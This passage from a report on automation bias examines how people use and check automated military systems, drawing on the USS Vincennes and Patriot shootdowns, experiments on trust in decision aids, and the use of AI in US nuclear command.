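| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to defy it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought nuclear use was almost equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs either felt less certain of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or thought backing down to a machine would be easier to justify. The study cannot separate these explanations.

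The results are modest evidence that automation could strengthen a nuclear threat. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect, across all three samples. Participants also had confirmation that the system was real and switched on, which Horowitz and colleagues had expected a government to find hard to prove. The MPs were also answering a survey rather than making a decision that could put British cities at risk.

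Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and the one in their experiment is far more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter reportedly waited for nuclear explosions and then left the launch to an officer. The imagined system would fire on reports of conventional missiles or aircraft, so a warning error like the one in 1983, when Oko reported five missiles that did not exist, could start a nuclear war. In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by 13 percentage points. The MPs' estimates did not differ significantly, perhaps because they expected a government to test the system before using it. The Soviet military had accepted Oko only nine months before its false alarm.

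## Automated air defence in combat: USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

No country has had to operate its nuclear command system during a nuclear attack, but crews have used two highly automated conventional air-defence systems in combat. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot each combine radar, computers and guided missiles, as SAGE did on a continental scale. Crews using them have shot down aircraft that posed no threat, although the operators had the power to prevent it.

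### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai and killed all 290 people aboard. The best account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Aegis had recorded its sensor data and most of the operators' button presses on tape, so Fogarty could check the crew's memories against the tapes almost second by second. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain, Will Rogers, and his two senior advisers.

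Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. They had fired at its helicopter, and at 6.43 GMT the ship opened fire on them. One of its guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where military and civilian aircraft shared an airport.

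Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6.50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 6.51 | 28 miles, about 7,000 feet | Announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
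| 6.52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 6.53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports that the aircraft is descending; Rogers decides to fire |
| 6.54.05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 6.54.43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

An aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code, and Aegis recorded only one code from Flight 655, of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. The sailor responsible for identification was also using a separate terminal, where he had to move the query area by hand. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered the query, since the atmosphere that day could carry radio signals unusually far. The sailor announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large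 screen in front of the captain. Somebody had checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

The aircraft's track number also changed. Vincennes first called it 4474. A minute later the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over a data link as 4131, and the computers correctly dropped the first number and kept the second. At 6.51 a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone on Vincennes who called up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's data. One operator did so for five seconds, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 and 450 knots, although it never flew faster than about 385. Fogarty ruled out a fault in which the link gave two aircraft the same number at once, but this does not rule out confusion from a person using the old number. Nobody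 has shown that this misled Rogers.

The altitude error is harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began calling out its range and altitude in every gap in the conversation, and said it was descending. It had been climbing since take-off, as the readout on his own console showed. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had confused range with altitude, or had called out only the falling range, which others took for altitude. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously makes the data fit that belief. Several of the crew also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through about half a minute after the missile hit it.

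The large screens could not show altitude. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had an altitude readout on his console, but he passed on the false report without looking at the readout. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the investigators. On Sides, 18 miles away, two men watched the aircraft climb and took it for an airliner carrying pilgrims. Their captain also judged it harmless, though his decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him.

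### Three minutes and 40 seconds

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had meant to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 12 miles away. At 380 knots an aircraft covers just over six miles a minute, so waiting gave him a little over a minute more.

The false reports of a descent reached him in the last 20 to 30 seconds. That was too little time to reconsider what the aircraft was, but enough to read its altitude off a console. In terms of the first section's model, the crew skipped a check that would have taken a few seconds.

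People also slowed the firing. The officer who had to authorise the missiles had learned the job mainly by doing it, and he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. Meanwhile, the missile supervisor pressed the button more than 20 times to request permission to illuminate the target with radar. The missiles left the ship 17 seconds after Rogers turned his key.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last false report might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was. He argued that the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered any warnings, and that an attacker could have struck from its true altitude.

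Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists how Fogarty contradicted him on each point. Crowe was right that a climbing aircraft could still have been hostile. But Fogarty's report calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so a correct altitude report would have given Rogers a reason to hesitate. The unanswered warnings were weaker evidence of hostility than they seemed, because the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to listen to the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

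### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended a study of how stress affects the crews of ships like Vincennes, and Crist wanted the Navy to measure the effect of overload in simulated battles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. He and Crowe accused nobody on the ship of negligence.

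In 1990 the Office of Naval Research began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In one of its experiments, published in 1999, the psychologists Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty put teams of naval officers through simulated air-defence scenarios before and after training. The officers learned to notice signs of stress in one another and to pass on information before anybody asked for it, which leaves less to discuss under pressure. The trained teams improved significantly and did better than a control group without the training.

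This is useful evidence that training can improve teamwork under load, although people in a simulator are not in danger. Such training addresses only part of what went wrong on Vincennes, where the petty officer was already volunteering information at every opportunity, but the information was false. Sharing it faster without checking it would have spread his error sooner. The programme also developed an experimental display that showed the evidence for and against an aircraft being a threat, which seems closer to what Rogers and his adviser lacked.

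### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's computer also classifies the objects its radar detects, a task that Aegis left to people in 1988. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, in later years at the Army Research Laboratory.

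A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down Soviet warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost anything falling through that region would have been hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft are common and objects are much easier to misidentify. Its operators also had few chances to influence an automatic engagement once it had begun.

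When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too quickly for the slower mode, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley writes that the Army came home overconfident and then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the risks of relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people responsible for the system and its training.

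### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have based the rules on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

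A transponder signal would have prevented the classification, but the battery received none. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit had no warning light for some failures of this kind. The battery could query the aircraft's encrypted code but had not loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power could not have answered either query. Two identification codes are a weaker safeguard than two independent checks if both codes depend on the same transponder. American missile warning avoids this weakness by seeking confirmation from two different kinds of sensor.

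The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

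The classification error therefore also created the time pressure. A crew that believed a missile was about to hit the battery had to believe it had only a minute to act, when the target was really a friendly aircraft flying home and there was no deadline.

Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that a failed transponder led to the misidentification and that the crew followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed seven other contributory factors, including those rules. The British explanation is more useful because a military force has to expect some transponders to fail.

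### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to make missile launches depend on a person again. Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April a battalion's tactical director saw a report of an incoming ballistic missile, but it was a false track caused by radar interference. Hawley writes that the director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile's own seeker detected an American F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit the aircraft, which Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

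The director used "ready" to mean prepared, but for a battery in automatic mode it amounted to permission to fire, so an order meant as a safeguard led to a launch. Lewis Clapp had noticed this kind of mismatch between designers' and users' words in the 1960s.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army taught them. He also doubts that they knew an aircraft was there. If he is right, a working transponder could not have saved White, because there was no aircraft at the false track to answer a query. In a summary report, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, instead wrote that the aircraft itself had been classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley's account is more detailed and better explains how a missile fired at a false track could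 hit a fighter.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot performed well in 2003 in its main role, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each of the two mistaken engagements. But Patriot engaged only 11 targets, so the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of its engagements. When real attackers are this rare, even a very small error rate among friendly aircraft produces a large share of the alarms. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 18 per cent figure leaves out any false tracks that crews rejected.

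The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which the Army had designed for heavy missile attacks, suited this war poorly. It recommended giving operators more control and fixing the encrypted identification system, which had already performed badly in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that the Pentagon had never been determined enough to fix that system.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force's immediate remedy was to withdraw the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and require its own approval for each shot. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so nobody found out how many would have got through under the rule.

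### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching for rare faults over long periods. Someone who has only been watching notices a problem later and needs longer to take over than someone who has been doing the work. Operators also learn to skip checks after long spells without an error.

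Hawley argues that automation often requires more expertise from operators, because they have to know how the system reaches its classifications to recognise a bad one. The Army had relied on short courses and drills with set answers. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" over such weapons but never clearly defined it, and Hawley saw officials treat the requirement as met when somebody was sitting at the console.

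Hawley had warned of these problems 11 years before the war, which gave him a motive to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that told crews to trust the system. Two accidents cannot establish his broader claim that people may be unable to supervise a complex automated system reliably, though laboratory work on automation bias gives it some support.

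The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley still found in 2017 that training was too short and that operators changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### Opposite errors

The computer on Vincennes had Flight 655's altitude right, but people got it wrong. In the Patriot cases, the computer was wrong, and people accepted its classification or failed to stop it. A rule telling crews to trust the computer might have saved Flight 655, but such a rule helped to destroy the Tornado. Telling crews to trust their own judgement instead would have had roughly the reverse effect.

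The contrast is only partial. Poor design contributed to the errors on Vincennes, because the identification terminal did not follow the aircraft and the large screens did not show its altitude. The Army had also chosen the classification rules, training and operating mode that made Patriot's errors lethal.

Checking the warning against a second source would have helped both Rogers and the crew that shot at the Tornado. Rogers's adviser had a second source on his console but ignored it, and the Patriot crew had no data link to one. The officers who rejected NORAD's false attack warning in November 1979 had checked it against a second source.

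None of this justifies returning to manual air defence. In a hypothetical attack where ten missiles arrive within a minute, an operator who needs 20 seconds to approve each shot can engage only three. Hawley accepts that a crew facing a mass attack must give the system considerable freedom, and he warns that too little trust can also be fatal. Ships in the Persian Gulf similarly had little time to respond to Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, whose flight time Crowe put at a matter of seconds.

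### What carries over to nuclear decisions

Nuclear leaders may also have only minutes to decide, but their deadline depends partly on policy. A ship may sink if its crew waits too long to shoot at a missile. A President whose forces can survive an attack and still retaliate does not have to hurry, and launching early would not stop the warheads already on their way.

Air defence most needs automation for a narrow task, predicting where a missile will be and guiding an interceptor to it. Deciding whether to retaliate, against whom and on what scale is a different task, and success in the first is no evidence of competence in the second. Errors also have different consequences. An interceptor fired at a false track usually hits nothing, as would have happened on 2 April if White had been elsewhere, but a nuclear missile fired on a false warning still hits its target.

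Real attacks are even rarer in nuclear warning than in air defence. Patriot crews saw nine enemy missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. None of the thousands of conferences that NORAD's warnings set off in 1979 and 1980 concerned a real attack. Even an extremely accurate nuclear warning system could therefore produce only false alarms.

Another advantage of air defence is that crews can test their systems against drones and aircraft, and combat eventually shows whether the systems work. Nuclear commanders can test their sensors and rehearse their procedures, but they have no real attacks to show how often people and machines together reach the right decision. But testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. Hawley writes that Patriot had produced some of the same kinds of error in operational tests before 2003, and the Army still sent it to Iraq with crews trained to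 trust it.

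## Experiments on how people use automated advice

Investigators could reconstruct what the crews of Vincennes and the Patriot batteries did with their computers' data, but they could not rerun the engagements without the computers. Experimenters can give a decision aid to one group, withhold it from another, and deliberately make it give wrong advice. They have done this with students, pilots, members of the public and, recently, army cadets. Most counted how often people followed the aid's advice. Fewer checked whether people reached the right answer, and only a few recorded how long the decision took.

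### The tasks left over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument for why people check machines badly, and it predates most of these experiments. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Operators there, as in SAGE, were left with whatever the designer could not automate, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

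Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use, so a good manual operator who has spent years monitoring may be no better than a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant takes more skill than usual to control. They may not know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

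Watching for rare faults is also hard, as Hawley later told the Army. Bainbridge cited research that found even a highly motivated person can do it effectively for only about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

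Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that nobody can check a computer's steps as it works, because it can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account. She called the operator's job "an impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and the designer may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

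She was reasoning mostly from industrial practice and had little data. One study she cited, by Ephrath in 1980, found that a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his workload. In the first section's model, the checking time c is then added to the manual work instead of replacing it.

She proposed expensive remedies, such as having operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. The most successful automatic systems might need the most operator training, because people rarely had to intervene. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The Winter Study Group had reasoned similarly about quick reactions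 to missile warnings.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having better information, and errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem the machine did not flag.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research from the 1990s, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when they passed points on a map or when any of four gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The eight flights, each about eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The students knew that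 the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. Skitka reports the totals and most of the other figures, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
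| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid caught nearly all of the six unannounced events, so these were not hard to see, but students with the aid had largely stopped looking. On average, those with the aid guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Having a low opinion of a machine evidently does not make people check it. The aid also did not free enough attention to improve their steering, and they found the task as difficult as students without it did.

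The aid still improved the total score, adding about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and losing about six on the other 12. If each mistake it caused had been more than 1.8 times as harmful as each mistake it prevented, it would have done more harm than good. In missile warning, where a false attack warning matters far more than a late routine report, the rare failures could easily outweigh the gains.

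### Redirecting a missile in flight

Around the turn of the century, the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect to a new target in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked how much of the retargeting decision a computer should make. They used a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 4 it suggests one option, at level 7 it acts and then informs the operator, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator.

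Cummings and Guerlain separated finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead from choosing the best of them. The first task follows fixed rules, so they considered it suitable for level 7. The second is harder to automate because an operator might know something the program could not take into account, such as that intelligence officers expect another target to appear soon.

They tested the second part on 64 engineering students, using a printed table of missiles and targets. The students had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz. Each then solved one problem with the table alone and one with added symbols showing the computer's ranking of three candidate missiles. For half the students, extra intelligence made that ranking wrong.

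The ranking made students significantly faster, whether it was right or wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Those who saw a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than those who saw a correct one. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, so the ranking may not have caused all the additional errors. Cummings and Guerlain accepted that their test could not establish the cause, but they removed the recommendation from their next prototype, which would find the candidates automatically and leave the operator to compare them.

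One study compared how pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft with and without an automated aid. Pilots who got correct advice did better than those with no aid, but pilots who got wrong advice did worse. The researchers recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and not tell the pilot what to do. This is somewhat slower, because the pilot has to work out the action.

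In a later strike-planning experiment, reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues found that people used the automation more often when they had less time, though their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Using it more under pressure is sensible if the machine is reliable, but it also means that people rely on it most when they have the least time to check it.

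### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.

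In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave an opinion, which participants could accept or reject. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its answer was right. Participants received no advice in the remaining rounds.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Telling them the AI was well tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points, and harder images raised it by about 3.5. Skill mattered more, with people who got every practice round wrong switching on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right.

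Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people already knew about AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience in one index. The estimated chance that people would switch their answer on AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding and trust AI too much, and experts know when to question it.

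The curve is plausible, but it measures switching rather than error. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as someone who does the opposite. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI helped people switch at the right times. Among participants who had done badly when practising the task, the share of result-changing switches that were improvements was about half at the lowest level of AI background and nearly 70 per cent at the highest. But very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

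The task also made good judgement difficult. The average participant got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and the advice was designed to be right only about half the time. Participants therefore had little to gain from trusting either the advice or themselves.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds correct, against 52 per cent for the comparison group.

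The cadets were also better than the civilians at resisting wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the estimated chance of following a wrong AI recommendation was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. That difference is adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove this. The civilians also came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

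The cadets also paid more attention than the young civilians to the adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues call this better calibrated trust. The phrase fairly describes the cadets' attitude, but the distinction could not have made them more accurate, because the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other.

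### Refusing good advice

People can also ignore correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did this 44 per cent of the time and civilians 45 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice.

Those two figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have had AI advice. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of those 516 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, although they got 77 per cent right in practice. The count almost certainly includes cadets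 who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives definitions that avoid this problem. Over-reliance means abandoning a correct answer for wrong advice, and incorrect self-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. If the person and the machine agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. By this standard, it is unknown how often cadets refused good advice, and their rate might well differ from the civilians'.

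*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems, provides better evidence that under-reliance is common. Teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them 1.7 per cent of the times they were initially right. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled more than 10 per cent of the teams that had been right.

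People therefore find agreement between machines persuasive even when both machines are wrong. Two AI systems trained on similar data may be much less independent than the satellites and radars that the US missile warning system compares, and a person who sees the AI systems agree may not know this.

### Officers and faster plans

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI as an adviser on strategic decisions. They trusted it more if its purpose was not lethal, it was precise, and it came with some human control and international oversight. The survey recorded stated attitudes and did not test whether the officers could tell good advice from bad.

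The US Air Force has measured performance in a series of experiments called DASH. In the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, AI tools and American, Canadian and British operators planned responses to simulated military problems. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of people's.

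Despite this large advantage in speed and quality, the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). He had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The company behind the best tool had first prepared its inputs by normalising all the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. Writing such plans was also only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces could carry out.

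The 18 minutes saved therefore exclude preparation time, and Henley does not say how long people took to check the machines' plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good start that still needed work. If finishing and checking a plan took ten minutes, the saving would fall to eight minutes.

The result also illustrates Bainbridge's problem. An officer reviewing the best tool's plans would encounter a bad one about three times in a hundred, and similar officers wrote unworkable plans about half the time. He might still spot the bad ones, since finding a flaw is often easier than writing a good plan, but the published results do not show whether he would.

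More options also take longer to read. In the previous experiment, the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. If a staff that used to compare three plans received 90 and spent 30 seconds on each, reading them would take 45 minutes. In practice, a computer would have to discard most of the plans first, and the staff would never see those.

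### Tests of remedies

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several kinds of training as a remedy. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and a second learned that they must. A third also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 in the first group. Telling students that they must verify made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. No form of training reduced omissions. Skitka does not report how much time the extra checking took.

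A second crew member did not help either. He watched the same screen as the pilot and had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so he added little independent information. The result suggests that adding people is not a safeguard in itself. It is weaker evidence about adding a second headquarters with its own sensor data, the kind of check that exposed NORAD's false displays.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they did in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected signals that were not there, much as the crew of the Vincennes wrongly remembered an airliner descending.

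Explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation written by a language model. With explanations they relied on the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong, so they were not meaningfully more accurate. Those who read the most persuasive explanations also took much longer to answer.

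Researchers have tested the effect of information about the machine's reliability less well. In the aircraft experiments, the "well tested" label made people somewhat more willing to follow advice, but it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A confidence display that tracked accuracy might do better, because an officer could save his checking for doubtful cases. But he might then skip the cases where the machine reported high confidence in a wrong answer, as Oko did in 1983.

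None of these experiments forced people to wait before accepting advice. A delay is easy to impose and takes a known amount of time, but it would improve accuracy only if people used it to examine evidence. Petrov's 23-minute wait settled whether the warning was real, but a thirty-second wait with the same screen and no other source might help very little.

The remaining option is to redesign the display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and that no single design philosophy avoids every risk. Leaving out the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did, prevents people from copying a wrong one, but it also loses the speed that the recommendation was meant to provide.

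### From ten aircraft to one warning

A survey participant who misidentifies an aircraft loses nothing, and the cadets received a small course credit just for taking part. Horowitz and Kahn note research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. If so, a leader might dismiss a correct warning of a nuclear attack. Yet the Vincennes crew misread their data when they believed their lives were at stake, so fear does not reliably make people more careful.

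A bigger difference is how often the advice was wrong. People in these experiments received wrong advice several times within an hour, whereas a warning officer might see a machine work correctly for years before it failed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments with frequent faults may therefore understate how often people would make errors with a reliable warning system. Reproducing rare faults would be laborious, because an experimenter would need about 20,000 trials to observe 20 errors from an aid that erred once in 1,000 cases.

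The aircraft surveys also could not measure omissions, because participants could reconsider only after receiving advice. In missile warning, an omission would mean missing a real attack that the computers failed to report.

The experimenters could also score every answer, since each aircraft was either friendly or hostile. A President has to decide whether a warning is real and then how to respond, and only the first question is sure to have a right answer. He would decide perhaps once, with advisers on the telephone and little practice with the systems behind their advice. No experiment has come close to those conditions. The nearest evidence comes from trained pilots and cadets, who had practised the task minutes or years before they needed it.

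## AI in nuclear command since 2024

The United States is replacing much of its Cold War command equipment, and its commanders want to use AI in the new system. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, that many existing components use analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He added that it needed data scientists and still had work to do before it could adopt AI in the nuclear systems.

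Governments keep most of the details secret, so it matters whether a claim concerns equipment in use, a project under development, an official's intention or an outsider's inference. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The only nuclear use they named was cyber defence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, arguing that militaries are adopting AI rapidly, but not for nuclear decisions. None of the public accounts identifies a modern AI system that any country uses to judge a missile warning or recommend a nuclear response.

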